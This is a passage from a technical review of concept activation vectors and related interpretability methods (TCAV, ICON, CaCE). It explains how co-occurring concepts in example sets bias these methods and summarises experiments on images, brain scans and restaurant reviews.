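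The classifiers for NSAIDs performed better than chance, but the concept had only a small and unclear effect on the predictions. Mincu and colleagues suggest that the CAV may not represent NSAIDs properly or that the network may depend on them only slightly. The choice of negative examples could also explain the result, because kidney injuries in patients who didn't take NSAIDs must have had some other cause, and the network may respond to that cause just as strongly.

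An extreme example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that only NSAIDs and infections cause kidney injuries, that each always does so, and that 20% of patients have an infection whether or not they take NSAIDs. Among injured patients who took NSAIDs, 20% have an infection. Among those who didn't, all of them do. The imbalance is −0.8, so the CAV is

$$u_{\text{NSAID}} - 0.8\,u_{\text{infection}}$$

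If the network gives both causes equal weight, the derivative is only 0.2 times the real effect of NSAIDs. Controlling for the outcome has removed one imbalance but created another. Mincu and colleagues did not match the patients on other causes of injury. They warn that an unforeseen confounder can make a CAV significant, but the example shows that a real influence can also nearly disappear.

### What attacks and controlled data have tested

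Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, tested whether someone could tamper with a concept test by changing its example images. They slightly changed the pixels of the positive images so that their activations moved towards those of unrelated photographs. Before the attack, stripes had a higher relative score for "zebra" than dots or zigzags. Afterwards, dots scored higher than stripes in every layer, and zigzags scored higher than stripes in some layers.

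The formula for the relative CAV suggests why. If the altered images no longer move the activations towards stripes, $u_C$ disappears and mostly $-u_D$ remains. The score then depends on the network's response to the comparison concept, even though it is still labelled as a score for stripes. Brown and Kvinge changed only the striped images, so the comparison did not protect against a fault in one of the sets.

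This experiment concerns deliberate tampering rather than co-occurring concepts, and an analyst can usually prevent tampering by using images from a trusted source. A similar problem can arise without tampering. Brown and Kvinge found that adding random noise to the example images also changed ordinary TCAV scores. If an analyst collects sharp catalogue pictures of pines and blurred phone pictures of birches, image quality becomes another co-occurring concept.

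Testing relative CAVs as a control would require a network whose real response to each concept is known, and comparison sets in which the imbalance varies from none to complete. A search found no such study. Mincu and colleagues come fairly close with an artificial dataset in which each of two concepts changed five features and determined one label. The derivative for each label was clearly different from zero only for the concept that determined it, as it should be. But the two concepts had separate features and labels, and each CAV compared the presence of a concept with its absence, so the results support the general method but don't test the comparison of one concept with another when a third is confounded. The case for relative CAVs as a control therefore rests on the algebra, which assumes that the layer adds concepts together.

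### Choosing and varying the comparison concept

The analyst should choose a comparison concept that matches the target in everything except what she wants to test. For pines, she might use birches in the same landscapes and seasons, taken by the same photographers. She then counts snow and the other concepts on her list in both sets, as she would with random negatives. She should remove photographs that show both trees. If 30% of the birch photographs also contain pines, the pine component falls from 1 to 0.7.

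The comparison concept should not resemble the co-occurring one. Birches have white bark, and a network might represent it partly as snow. If the bark moves the activations 0.2 along the snow direction, the relative CAV has a snow component of −0.2 even though the counts match. The score for pines is then 0. Sorting photographs without either tree by their position along the CAV could reveal this problem, because the snowy ones would gather at the birch end.

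A single comparison can't show whether a result is due to the target or to the comparison concept, so the analyst should use several. They should include some that are close to the target and some that share less with it. Winter birches and winter larches remove what trees have in common. Snowy cabins and snowy boulders don't, so they can show whether trees matter at all. Some patterns would be informative:

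- Pines score high against cabins and boulders but vary around 0.5 against other trees. The network probably responds to trees in general.
- Pines score high against birches but not against larches, cabins or boulders. The network probably responds to birches, by lowering the husky output.
- Pines score high against everything. This is the best evidence for pines, unless another concept is more common in the pine photographs than in all the comparison sets.

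Agreement among the comparisons is weaker evidence if they all use the same pine photographs. Suppose that the network responds only to snow, and the analyst compares one set of pines with five different sets, all balanced for snow and equally noisy. The five results all agree whenever the noise in the pine set lies further towards snow, or further away from it, than the noise in every comparison set. This happens by chance one time in three, because the pine set is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six. If the analyst used new pine photographs for each comparison, the results would be independent and would all agree by chance only one time in sixteen.

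Combining many comparison concepts in one negative set reduces the influence of each. With 16 perpendicular concepts in equal numbers, each contributes a component a sixteenth as long as the pine component, and their combined length is a quarter of it. If the negative set shows as much snow as the pine images do, the relative CAV is almost the same as an ordinary CAV with balanced negatives, and the score again gives information about pines on their own.

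### Significance tests without a random batch

The standard significance test trains the CAV repeatedly, with new random negatives each time. A relative CAV is built from two fixed sets, so there is no random batch to replace. If the analyst computes the difference of means 500 times from the same pines and birches, she gets 500 identical scores, which can't show how much the score would change with other photographs. A classifier with some randomness in its training would give slightly different scores, but the differences would reflect only how stable the training is.

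The analyst therefore has to resample both the concept images and the negatives. Schnoor and colleagues treat both as random when they analyse how much TCAV scores vary, which suits this case better than treating the concept images as fixed. The remedy that Wenkmann and Garreau studied, adding more random images, is also harder to apply here because every extra negative must be a photograph of the comparison concept.

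Ideally, the analyst should resample by collecting new photographs. If she has only the original sets, she can draw from each of them with replacement, keeping 80 snowy photographs in each draw. The draws share the noise in the original photographs, so a t-test on them can again indicate an influence of pines that doesn't exist. She should instead check whether the average derivative has the same sign in at least 97.5% of the draws, which corresponds to the usual 5% threshold.

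She can also compare the result with a baseline from shuffled labels. She pools the pines and birches, assigns the labels "pine" and "birch" at random, and computes a new CAV, repeating this many times. The average derivative works better for this comparison than the TCAV score. If the rest of the network is linear, about half of the shuffled CAVs have a TCAV score of 1, so a score of 1 for the real labels would not be unusual. She should leave the CAVs unscaled, because scaling would make the small differences between shuffled sets as long as the difference between the real sets.

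Comparing a classifier's performance with that of classifiers for shuffled labels can show that the layer represents some difference between the two groups, but not that the difference affects the prediction. Mincu and colleagues made this comparison by shuffling their labels 1,000 times. Their classifiers for treatment with antibiotics were only 61 to 65% accurate, but this was clearly better than with shuffled labels.

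Ordinary shuffling can't detect confounding in a relative CAV, for the same reason it can't in an ordinary one. With pines and snowless palms, the snow component of the shuffled CAVs has a standard deviation of about 0.08. The real CAV's snow component is 0.8, so the test would find that pines have a highly significant influence on a network that doesn't use them.

The analyst can fix this for any concept she has labelled by shuffling the labels separately within the snowy and the snowless photographs, which preserves the number of each label in both groups. Every shuffled CAV then has the same snow imbalance as the real one, 0.8, and the real derivative no longer stands out from the shuffled ones. This test has little power when pines are compared with palms, because no palm photograph shows snow and only the 20 snowless pines can exchange labels with palms. When pines are compared with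 winter birches, each group contains equal numbers of pines and birches, so all 200 photographs contribute.

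## Adjusting for other concepts after the examples are fixed

Sometimes an analyst can't balance her examples, because a hospital archive is closed or almost every pine photograph she can find shows snow. She can instead keep the examples she has and change the calculation. Every method for doing this relies on an assumption about how the concepts relate to each other, and a wrong assumption can make the result worse than no adjustment.

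### Predicting the activations from the label

A linear classifier predicts the concept label from the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, do the reverse. Their pattern-based CAV is the vector $h$ that best predicts the activations from the label:

$$\min_{h,\,b}\ \sum_i \left\| a_i - t_i\,h - b \right\|^2 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad h = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

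Here $a_i$ stands for the activations of image $i$, $t_i$ is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is a constant vector. With these labels, the solution is the mean activation of the images that show the concept minus the mean activation of those that don't.

The pattern-based CAV addresses noise. Suppose pines move the activations along one axis, and the noise has a variance of 0.1 in every direction plus an extra variance of 1 along a diagonal at 45 degrees. A classifier can separate the two sets better by tilting away from the diagonal, so that the extra noise partly cancels. Its direction is then about 40 degrees away from the true one, according to the formula that Pahde and colleagues derive for this case. The pattern-based CAV stays on the axis because the noise averages out.

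They compared both kinds of CAV with the true direction, which they measured from pairs of images with and without a concept. The pattern-based CAVs were closer to it than the classifier-based CAVs in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on three datasets, although the classifiers separated the images better. They also ran TCAV on a version of FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds, in which a single body part defines each class. The pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in two of the three networks reported, while the classifier-based CAVs gave less extreme scores. In the third network, every method did equally well. Distance from 0.5 ignores the sign of the effect, so a score of 0 for a part that raises the output would also count as perfect.

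The method assumes that everything else in the activations is unrelated to the label. Pahde and colleagues prove that such noise leaves the expected CAV unchanged. They also count the signals of other concepts as noise, but snow is related to the pine label in the husky photographs. The pattern-based CAV is a difference of means, so it keeps the full snow component of 0.7. The FunnyBirds test could not have revealed this weakness, because the other body parts were chosen at random for each bird.

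### Adding snow to the regression

If the analyst has labelled the snow, she can extend the same regression to both concepts:

$$a_i = b + t_i^{\text{pine}}\,h_{\text{pine}} + t_i^{\text{snow}}\,h_{\text{snow}} + \text{noise}$$

The vector $h_{\text{pine}}$ now describes how the activations differ between photographs with and without pines when the snow label is the same. In the husky model, it is $u_A$, with no snow component except from noise.

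The regression compares pines with random scenes separately in the snowy and snowless photographs, then takes a weighted average of the two differences. With the original 200 photographs, the snowy comparison gets 35% of the weight and the snowless comparison gets 65%. The noise in the snow component has a standard deviation of 0.063, the same as when the analyst weighted the photographs.

This method assumes that the layer adds the concepts together, and that the analyst has labelled every co-occurring concept that matters. It also still needs some photographs that show one concept without the other. If 99 of the 100 pine photographs and one of the 100 random ones showed snow, the noise would rise to 0.22, five times its level without adjustment. If the pine and snow labels matched in every photograph, the regression would have no unique solution.

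### Making the directions perpendicular

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust the CAVs directly. They train the CAVs for many concepts together and penalise any that point in similar or opposite directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha \left\| C C^{\top} - I \right\|_F^2$$

Each row of $C$ is one CAV of length one, so $CC^{\top}$ contains the cosine similarity between every pair of CAVs. The penalty adds up the squared differences between $CC^{\top}$ and the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}$, is the loss for pattern-based CAVs, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The analyst can also give particular pairs of concepts a larger or smaller penalty.

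The main test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Beards and neckties both appear mostly in pictures of men, so the ordinary CAVs for the two are similar. Another test used FunnyBirds images, generated so that each type of beak came with a particular type of tail 70% of the time. On both datasets, 300 rounds of training made the CAVs almost perpendicular.

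To check that the CAVs still represented their concepts, Erogullari and colleagues measured the probability that an image with a concept lies further along that concept's CAV than an image without it. On average, this probability fell only slightly, and with a moderate penalty it rose. Among individual concepts, it rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". With a very strong penalty, the average dropped sharply because the CAVs, though perpendicular, no longer represented the concepts.

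This check is weak evidence that a direction is right, because the concepts still co-occur in the images used for the check. In the husky photographs, for example, adding a little snow to a pure pine direction would raise the probability from 98.7% to 99.3%.

Changing images along the CAVs gives more direct evidence. Erogullari and colleagues shifted activations along each CAV and used a generative network to turn them back into pictures. Shifting along the ordinary "necktie" CAV also added moustaches and glasses to the faces, while shifting along the perpendicular CAV added mostly the necktie. Erogullari and colleagues show this in only a few example pictures.

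In a controlled experiment, 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others had an added timestamp. Half of the photographs with a timestamp also had a white box, compared with 10% of those without. Removing the timestamp direction from the network's activations was meant to stop the network from using the timestamp. Accuracy on clean photographs fell considerably with the ordinary CAV, but with the perpendicular CAV it was high on both clean photographs and photographs with timestamps. This is good evidence that the adjustment can help when two concepts are as separate as a timestamp and a box, but the experiment did not measure TCAV scores.

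### When perpendicular directions are wrong

The penalty gives the right answer in the husky model only if the network represents pines and snow along perpendicular directions and the two CAVs have errors of about the same size. If the analyst computes both CAVs from the same 200 photographs, each leans 35 degrees towards the other concept. Turning each by the same amount until they are perpendicular brings both almost exactly to the true directions.

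Now suppose she computes the snow CAV from a separate, balanced collection, so it is already correct. The two CAVs are 55 degrees apart, and the penalty turns each by about 17.5 degrees. Both results are worse than they were with the poorer snow data. The pine CAV keeps a snow component of 0.32, which is enough for a score of 1.0, and the snow CAV now points partly away from pines.

The network's directions for two concepts may also really overlap. In the earlier example, the pine and snow directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6, and balanced examples gave the correct CAV for each. Making the CAVs perpendicular would turn the pine CAV 18 degrees away from snow. If the husky output increased along the snow direction, adding a pine would raise it 0.6 times as much as adding snow, but the derivative along the new pine CAV would be only 0.32 times the derivative along the snow direction. If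 the later layers cancelled the overlap, adding a pine would have no effect, but the derivative along the new CAV would be negative for every photograph, giving a score of 0.

The analyst could reduce the penalty for pairs that she believes share a direction, but Erogullari and colleagues suggest increasing it for the pairs with the highest correlation or cosine similarity. Increasing the penalty does the most damage when the similarity comes from the network rather than the examples. Beards and moustaches, for instance, are both facial hair, so it makes sense for a network to represent them along similar directions.

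### Replacing labels with class averages

An earlier method uses the class labels to remove confounding. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, applied it to concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts from the image and then predict the class from those concepts. They treat each concept label as the sum of the real concept and the influence of a confounder, such as the lighting. The method has two stages:

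1. Replace each image's concept label with the average label for its class.
2. Train the model to predict these averages from the images, and then the class from the predicted averages.

The method comes from the theory of instrumental variables, where a researcher uses a quantity related to the cause of interest but not to the confounder. Here, that quantity is the class. If the confounder is independent of the class, it contributes the same amount to every class average and so cannot affect the differences between them.

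Bahadori and Heckerman tested the method on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 312 concepts. An annotator had marked one pelagic cormorant as definitely having a green back, apparently because of the colours and reflections in the picture. The average for the species was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the adjusted model predicted 0.11. The correct species was among the model's top five guesses 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5%. On artificial data with known concepts, more data did not remove the ordinary method's error due to confounding, but the adjustment reduced it.

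They also suggest using the averaged labels for TCAV, but did not test this. The averaged labels would not help the husky analyst, because snow is more common in photographs of huskies than of other dogs, which violates the assumption. Suppose that 40% of snowy photographs and 5% of snowless ones show pines, and that 70% of husky photographs and 10% of the others show snow. The averaged pine label is then about 0.30 for every husky and 0.09 for every other dog. A difference-of-means CAV weighted by these labels points from other dogs to huskies, so "pine tree" would score high for the class "husky". With only two classes, any other concept that is more common among huskies would also score high.

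### Dividing up the variance of a layer

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, replace the question that TCAV asks. They calculate how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains when the other concepts and the outcome are taken into account. The outcome is whatever the network predicts, such as a diagnosis. The method, Independent Canonical Concepts (ICON), needs a set of images that the network was not trained on, with labels for the outcome and every concept. It works as follows:

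1. Put the activations in a matrix $H$ and the labels in a matrix $C'$, with one row per image, and rescale every column to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
2. Find the weighted sum of activations $Hu$ and the weighted sum of labels $C'v$ that have the largest covariance, where $u$ and $v$ have length one. This technique is called partial least squares.
3. Subtract from each matrix the part that its own weighted sum explains, and repeat step 2 on what remains. Stop when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between activations and labels.
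4. For each pair, rank the labels by their squared weights in $v$. Add them to a regression that predicts $Hu$, starting with the highest weight, and credit each label with the additional variance it explains.
5. Multiply each credit by the strength with which that weighted sum appears across the layer, add up the results for each concept, and divide by the layer's total variance.

The importance of concept $k$ is therefore

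$$\mathrm{Imp}(k) = \sum_i \frac{\|\gamma_i\|^2\,\Delta SS_{i,k}}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

where $\Delta SS_{i,k}$ is the variance that concept $k$ adds in pair $i$, and $\gamma_i$ lists how strongly each activation follows that pair's weighted sum. The shares of all the concepts and the outcome, together with the share that none of them explains, add up to 1.

In this simple example, the layer has one activation, which is 1 for snow and 0 otherwise, plus noise with a variance of 0.1. The example omits the outcome. In the original 200 photographs, the pine and snow labels have a correlation of 0.70. The table compares ICON with three older measures based on $R^2$, the share of variance that a regression explains.

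| Measure | How it gives credit | Pine | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal $R^2$ | Variance explained by the concept alone | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Partial $R^2$ | Fall in $R^2$ when the concept is removed from the full regression | 0 | 0.36 |
| Shapley $R^2$ | Average gain over every order of adding the concepts | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| ICON | Gain when the concepts are added from strongest to weakest | 0 | 0.71 |

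Pines and snow usually appear together, so either can explain the same part of the activation. Marginal $R^2$ counts this shared part twice, partial $R^2$ assigns it to neither concept, and Shapley $R^2$ splits it. ICON assigns all of it to snow, which is correct in this case.

That rule is a convention, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, because the data alone can't show which concept the shared variance belongs to. If the activation responded equally to pines and snow, whichever ranked first would get 0.76 and the other only 0.13. The two rank almost equally in these photographs, so a slightly different sample could reverse the result. The rule keeps irrelevant concepts from getting credit, but it can hide a second concept that matters.

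A share of variance also differs from the sensitivity that TCAV measures. It has no sign, so it can't show whether snow raises or lowers the husky output, and it can include variation in a hidden layer that later layers don't use. The share also depends on how common the concept is. If only 1% of the photographs in the example showed snow, snow's share would fall from 0.71 to 0.09, even though the network would respond to snow in the same way.

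### A simulation with known answers

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on small computer-drawn images with 100 concepts. Fifteen of these influenced the images, and two of the fifteen also influenced the outcome, making them confounders. The other 85 had no influence on the images, so their true importance was zero. Sixty of the 85 were correlated with one of the fifteen, at a strength of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Another signal affected both the image and the outcome but had no label, so the outcome had to be used as a proxy for it.

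The experiment used 90 networks, one for each combination of six versions of the causal relationships, five layer widths and three random starts. The ground truth for each concept was how much of a layer's variance came from changing that concept in the program that generated the images. ICON and seven other methods received the same 500 test images and 30 of the concepts. A method's error was the share of the total credit it would have to move between concepts to match the ground truth.

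| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal $R^2$) |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial $R^2$) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial $R^2$) |

ICON was clearly more accurate in the internal layers, although it still misplaced between a fifth and a third of the credit. At the output, partial $R^2$ did slightly better.

The irrelevant concepts caused much of the difference. As their correlation with a relevant concept rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to them grew by a factor of 8 to 12 for linear probes, which score a concept by how well a linear model can predict it from the activations. The factor was 8 to 16 for marginal $R^2$, but only 1.0 to 1.2 for ICON. The correlation did not affect partial $R^2$ either, but partial $R^2$ assigned irrelevant concepts several times as much importance as ICON did, even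 when they were uncorrelated with anything.

That extra credit is probably due to chance. With 500 images, adding an irrelevant concept to a regression explains about one five-hundredth of the remaining variance by chance, and these contributions add up when a method tests 30 concepts. One layer before the output, partial $R^2$ needed about 5,000 images to match ICON's error, while ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images. ICON avoids most of these chance contributions because it uses only the strongest patterns that the activations and labels share.

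The simulation favours ICON in two ways. First, the ground truth is itself a share of variance, so the probes and CAVs lose accuracy partly because they measure something else, as Rane and colleagues point out. Second, the fifteen relevant concepts were independent of each other, so the simulation never included two labelled concepts that both influenced the images and often appeared together. That is the case in which giving the shared variance to the stronger concept does the most harm. The nearest case was the outcome, which was correlated with the confounders.

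### Artifacts that a skin-cancer network never saw

The second experiment used photographs of skin lesions from ISIC 2019. Rane and colleagues trained ten networks, drawing a microscope lens onto a larger percentage of the melanoma images for each one, from 0 to 90%. The more often the lens appeared in training, the more a network's accuracy depended on it. When they tested all ten on the same images, the lens's share of the credit under ICON, measured at the output, rose from about 0 to 43%. The credit is divided among nine artifacts and nine diagnoses. It excludes unexplained variance, which was about half of the output's variance in the two networks for which they report it.

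They then took the clean network, which was trained on images without the lens, and varied how often the lens appeared on melanomas in the test images, raising the correlation between the two from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers every time. The linear probe gave it up to 12%, and the scores for both ordinary and pattern-based CAVs stayed high. Every image with the lens showed a melanoma, so a CAV for "lens" would point partly towards melanoma, just as the pine CAV points towards snow.

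They also added a timestamp to some of the images that contained a lens, and tested a network that had learned to use the lens but had never seen a timestamp. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1% of the total importance. The pattern-based CAVs gave it about 9%, more than the 5.6% each of the 18 variables would get if all were equally important. The share given by the ordinary CAVs varied between 0.5% and 11% across test sets. So replacing a classifier with a pattern-based CAV did not remove the influence of the co-occurring concept.

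Rane and colleagues treat the true importance as zero because the networks never saw these artifacts in training. But a network can react to something new, and a dark ring around a lesion changes many pixels. They could have checked this by comparing the network's outputs for the same images with and without the lens. Even so, the methods gave very different results on a single unchanged network, which is strong evidence that the probe and CAV results depended on the choice of test images.

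### Binge drinking and brain age

The last experiment used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study, where nobody knows the true importance of each concept. One network, trained to distinguish binge drinkers from people who never binge, was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rane and colleagues tested it with 30 concepts. At the output, ICON assigned the largest share of importance to sex and almost none to binge drinking once sex was included. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it assigned importance to binge drinking, body mass index and a history of addiction too.

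They then trained a new network on a sample in which binge drinking was equally common among women and men. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so about two thirds of the advantage over guessing had disappeared. This shows how much accuracy a network can gain from sex in these data, but the new network is not the one that ICON tested. Further support comes from the first sample, where the correlation between sex and binge drinking was about 0.23. With groups of roughly equal size, a rule that used only sex would therefore be right about 61.5% of the time, and the first network did no better.

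A second network predicted people's age from their scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. At the output, ICON attributed 77% of the variance to age and less than 1% to all the other concepts together. The probe gave high scores to several concepts that correlate with age, especially employment status.

The 77% mostly reflects how accurate the network is, because for a single output, the top-ranked variable's share is its squared correlation with the prediction. Including the outcome can also hide shortcuts. Suppose that four independent concepts together determine age exactly, and that a network predicts age using only those four. The prediction would match age perfectly but have a correlation of only 0.5 with each concept. ICON would attribute the prediction entirely to age and not at all to the four concepts.

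Rane and colleagues therefore ran two further tests on the eight concepts that ICON or the probe had ranked highest after age. In the first, they built samples in which a concept was no longer correlated with age, which was possible for six of the eight. The prediction error did not change significantly for any of the six, which is good evidence that the network was not using them as substitutes for age. In the second, they checked whether each concept was still linked to the prediction after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. The date of the scan, reaction time and how often a person drinks alcohol had small but significant links. ICON had ranked these three highest after age. Neither test supported the three concepts that only the probe had ranked highly, although employment status could not be included in the first test.

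About 22% of the variance in the predicted ages remained unexplained. Rane and colleagues note that this remainder can come from concepts missing from the list or from concepts the network represents nonlinearly, and ICON can't distinguish the two. The example with one activation shows the risk of a missing label. If the analyst had not labelled snow, ICON would give pines a share of 0.35, the same as marginal $R^2$. The unexplained share would rise from 0.29 to 0.65, which might make her suspect that a concept was missing, but the result would not identify it as snow.

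## Checking the result by changing the concept itself

The analyst can also test "pine tree" without a CAV. She adds pines to her husky photographs, leaves the snow unchanged, and records how much the husky output changes. Unlike retraining on different data, this tests the network she wants to understand, but it is difficult to change the pines without changing anything else in the photographs.

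### Setting a concept and selecting images that show it

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect of a yes-or-no concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for an image $I$, and $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over images produced by some process $g$, such as street photography or a drawing program. $do(C=1)$ means putting the concept into every image, whatever else the image shows, and $do(C=0)$ means removing it from every image.

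Without the $do$ terms, the formula would compare images that happen to show the concept with images that don't. Suppose the husky output is 1 for a photograph with snow and 0 for one without. It averages 0.80 over the pine photographs and 0.10 over the random ones, and the difference of 0.70 comes entirely from the snow, which appears in more of the pine photographs. If the analyst pastes a pine into every random photograph, this adds no snow, so the average stays at 0.10 and the causal concept effect is zero.

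The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues note that this may not be possible when concepts exclude each other. The effect also depends on the images. If a network needs either snow or pines to recognise a husky, adding pines changes the output only in photographs without snow.

### Coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues first compared the causal concept effect with TCAV on drawings of a single bar. The network classified each bar as horizontal or vertical, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. Because they drew the images themselves, they could change a bar's colour without changing its position or width.

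When both colours were equally common in each class, recolouring had no effect on the output. They also report a TCAV result of zero, presumably meaning that the test found no influence, since a neutral TCAV score is 0.5. They then made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. The new network still ignored colour, with a causal effect of zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

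Whether this is a failure of the method or of the example sets depends on how they chose the examples for the CAV, which they don't report. Suppose they took red and green bars from the biased dataset. With classes of equal size, 90% of the red bars would be horizontal but only 10% of the green ones, an imbalance of 0.80. The difference of means would be

$$u_{\text{red}} + 0.8\,u_{\text{horizontal}}$$

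and a network that reads only orientation would give "red" a score of 1.0 for the class "horizontal". If half the bars in each set were horizontal, the examples could not explain the score. It would have to come from overlapping directions in the network, or from noise if they trained only one CAV.

Their other results favour the first explanation. In a milder version, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, and recolouring again had no effect. Goyal and colleagues also calculated the difference in average output between images of the two colours, and report 0.21. A network that uses only orientation should give 0.20 if the images have the same bias as the training data. So at least some of their test images were unbalanced. If the CAV examples came from the same collection, they were unbalanced too.

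The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can give a wrong result when colour and class are correlated in the data, but it doesn't show that balanced examples would also have failed. One could test this by keeping the same network and training the CAV on equal numbers of all four kinds of bar.

### Pasted objects and blond hair

Two further experiments used photographs. For COCO-Miniplaces, Goyal and colleagues pasted the same cut-out object, at a fixed size and position, onto pictures of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two classes because networks easily confuse them, and networks tended not to use the object when the classes were easy to tell apart. Because the researchers could leave the object out of any picture, they could measure its effect directly.

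For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they trained networks to distinguish women from men and tested how blond hair influenced the predictions. The photographs can't be retaken with different hair, so they used StarGAN, an image-editing network, to change the hair color and approximate the true effect.

The shares in the table are the percentages of each class that show the concept in training: red bars among horizontal and vertical bars, the object among bathrooms and showers, and blond hair among women and men. "Selected images" is the difference in average output between images with and without the concept.

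| Dataset | Shares | Causal effect | Selected images | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60 / 40 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99 / 50 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98 / 2 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99 / 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 60 / 40 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 99 / 50 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 95 / 5 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
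| COCO-Miniplaces | 99 / 1 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | 60 / 40 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | 99 / 50 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| CelebA | 95 / 5 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| CelebA | 98 / 2 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | 99 / 1 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The two columns use different scales, so comparing them does not support Goyal and colleagues' conclusion that TCAV overestimates the concept's importance throughout. A causal effect of 0.60 is the size of a change in the output, while a TCAV score is a share of images, so even a weak response can correctly score 1.0. The only clear error is in the first row, where the effect is zero but the score is well above 0.5. The concept had some effect in all the photograph experiments, so a score above 0.5 was correct there.

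Within COCO-Miniplaces, the TCAV scores put the four networks in the same order as the causal effects. This is weak support for TCAV, because the difference between selected images gives that order too. The networks that relied most on the object were also the ones whose data linked it most closely to the class, so a score that picked up only the bias in the examples would also produce this order.

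### When the image generator is confounded

For datasets whose images they could not redraw, Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder as a substitute for the $do$ operation. The autoencoder compresses an image into a short code, then generates an image from that code and labels for the class and the concept. In one method, they drew a random code and generated two images from it, one with the concept label on and one with it off. In the other, they encoded a real image, flipped its concept label, and compared the generated image with the original.

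The generator learns from the same pictures as the classifier, so it can learn the same associations. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that it might draw a car when the input specifies only a bicycle. If the generator reproduced the snow in the pine and random photographs, the calculated effect of pines would be 0.70, the same as the difference between selected photographs, even though the calculation looks like an intervention.

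Generating both images worked well. For COCO-Miniplaces, the estimated effects were 0.15, 0.31, 0.54 and 0.65, compared with true effects of 0.13, 0.33, 0.60 and 0.69. Redrawing a real image was less accurate. It gave 0.35 where the true effect was 0.69, and for bars with shares of 99 and 50 it gave 0.04 instead of 0.39. One possible reason is that the code still contained the object or the colour, so flipping the label changed only part of it.

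For CelebA, redrawing real images gave results within about 0.01 of StarGAN's for every network. The two methods could still share an error, because both use generators. If both generators had learned that blond people are usually women, they might have made the faces more feminine when they changed the hair.

Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on a generator, which they ran on coloured handwritten digits. First, they changed the class label itself, which should have a large effect, and measured 0.152 out of a maximum of about 0.2. Then they changed a made-up label assigned to images at random, which should have no effect, and measured 0.003. These checks can detect a generator that doesn't work at all, but not one that adds snow to pines, because the random label has no connection with any other concept. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't prove an estimate correct.

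### Captions on photographs

Kim and colleagues had earlier tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they partly knew. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each on a dataset with a different rate of wrong captions. In one dataset the caption always matched the picture, so a network could learn to use the caption, the picture, or both. They used accuracy on photographs without captions as an approximate ground truth, because a network that had relied on captions should do badly on them.

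For the caption CAVs, Kim and colleagues kept the caption and randomly shuffled all the other pixels, which destroyed the shape of any object in the photograph. If they had used whole photographs, every example with the word "cucumber" could also have shown a cucumber, and the CAV would have pointed towards both the word and the object.

The scores followed the ground truth closely. For cabs, the networks used the picture more than the caption at every noise level, and the picture had the higher score. For cucumbers, both the picture's score and the accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable.

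This suggests that TCAV can work when the examples isolate a concept that co-occurred with another in training. However, Kim and colleagues did not compare shuffled examples with whole photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shuffling helped. Shuffling keeps the colours, so a shuffled cucumber photograph is still greenish. It also adds a speckled texture that ordinary photographs lack. If the negative examples lacked this texture, the caption CAV would have pointed partly towards speckles.

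The ground truth is also incomplete. High accuracy on images without captions shows that a network can use the picture, but it might still rely on the caption when there is one. Adding the word "cab" to a cucumber photograph and checking whether the prediction changes would have tested this directly.

### Edited restaurant reviews

Text is easier to edit than photographs. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked people to rewrite restaurant reviews, changing only the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise. They started with 2,299 reviews and ended up with 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the opinion had changed as intended. Of the 176 pairs of edits that had the same original review and the same goal, most differed by at most one star in the overall rating.

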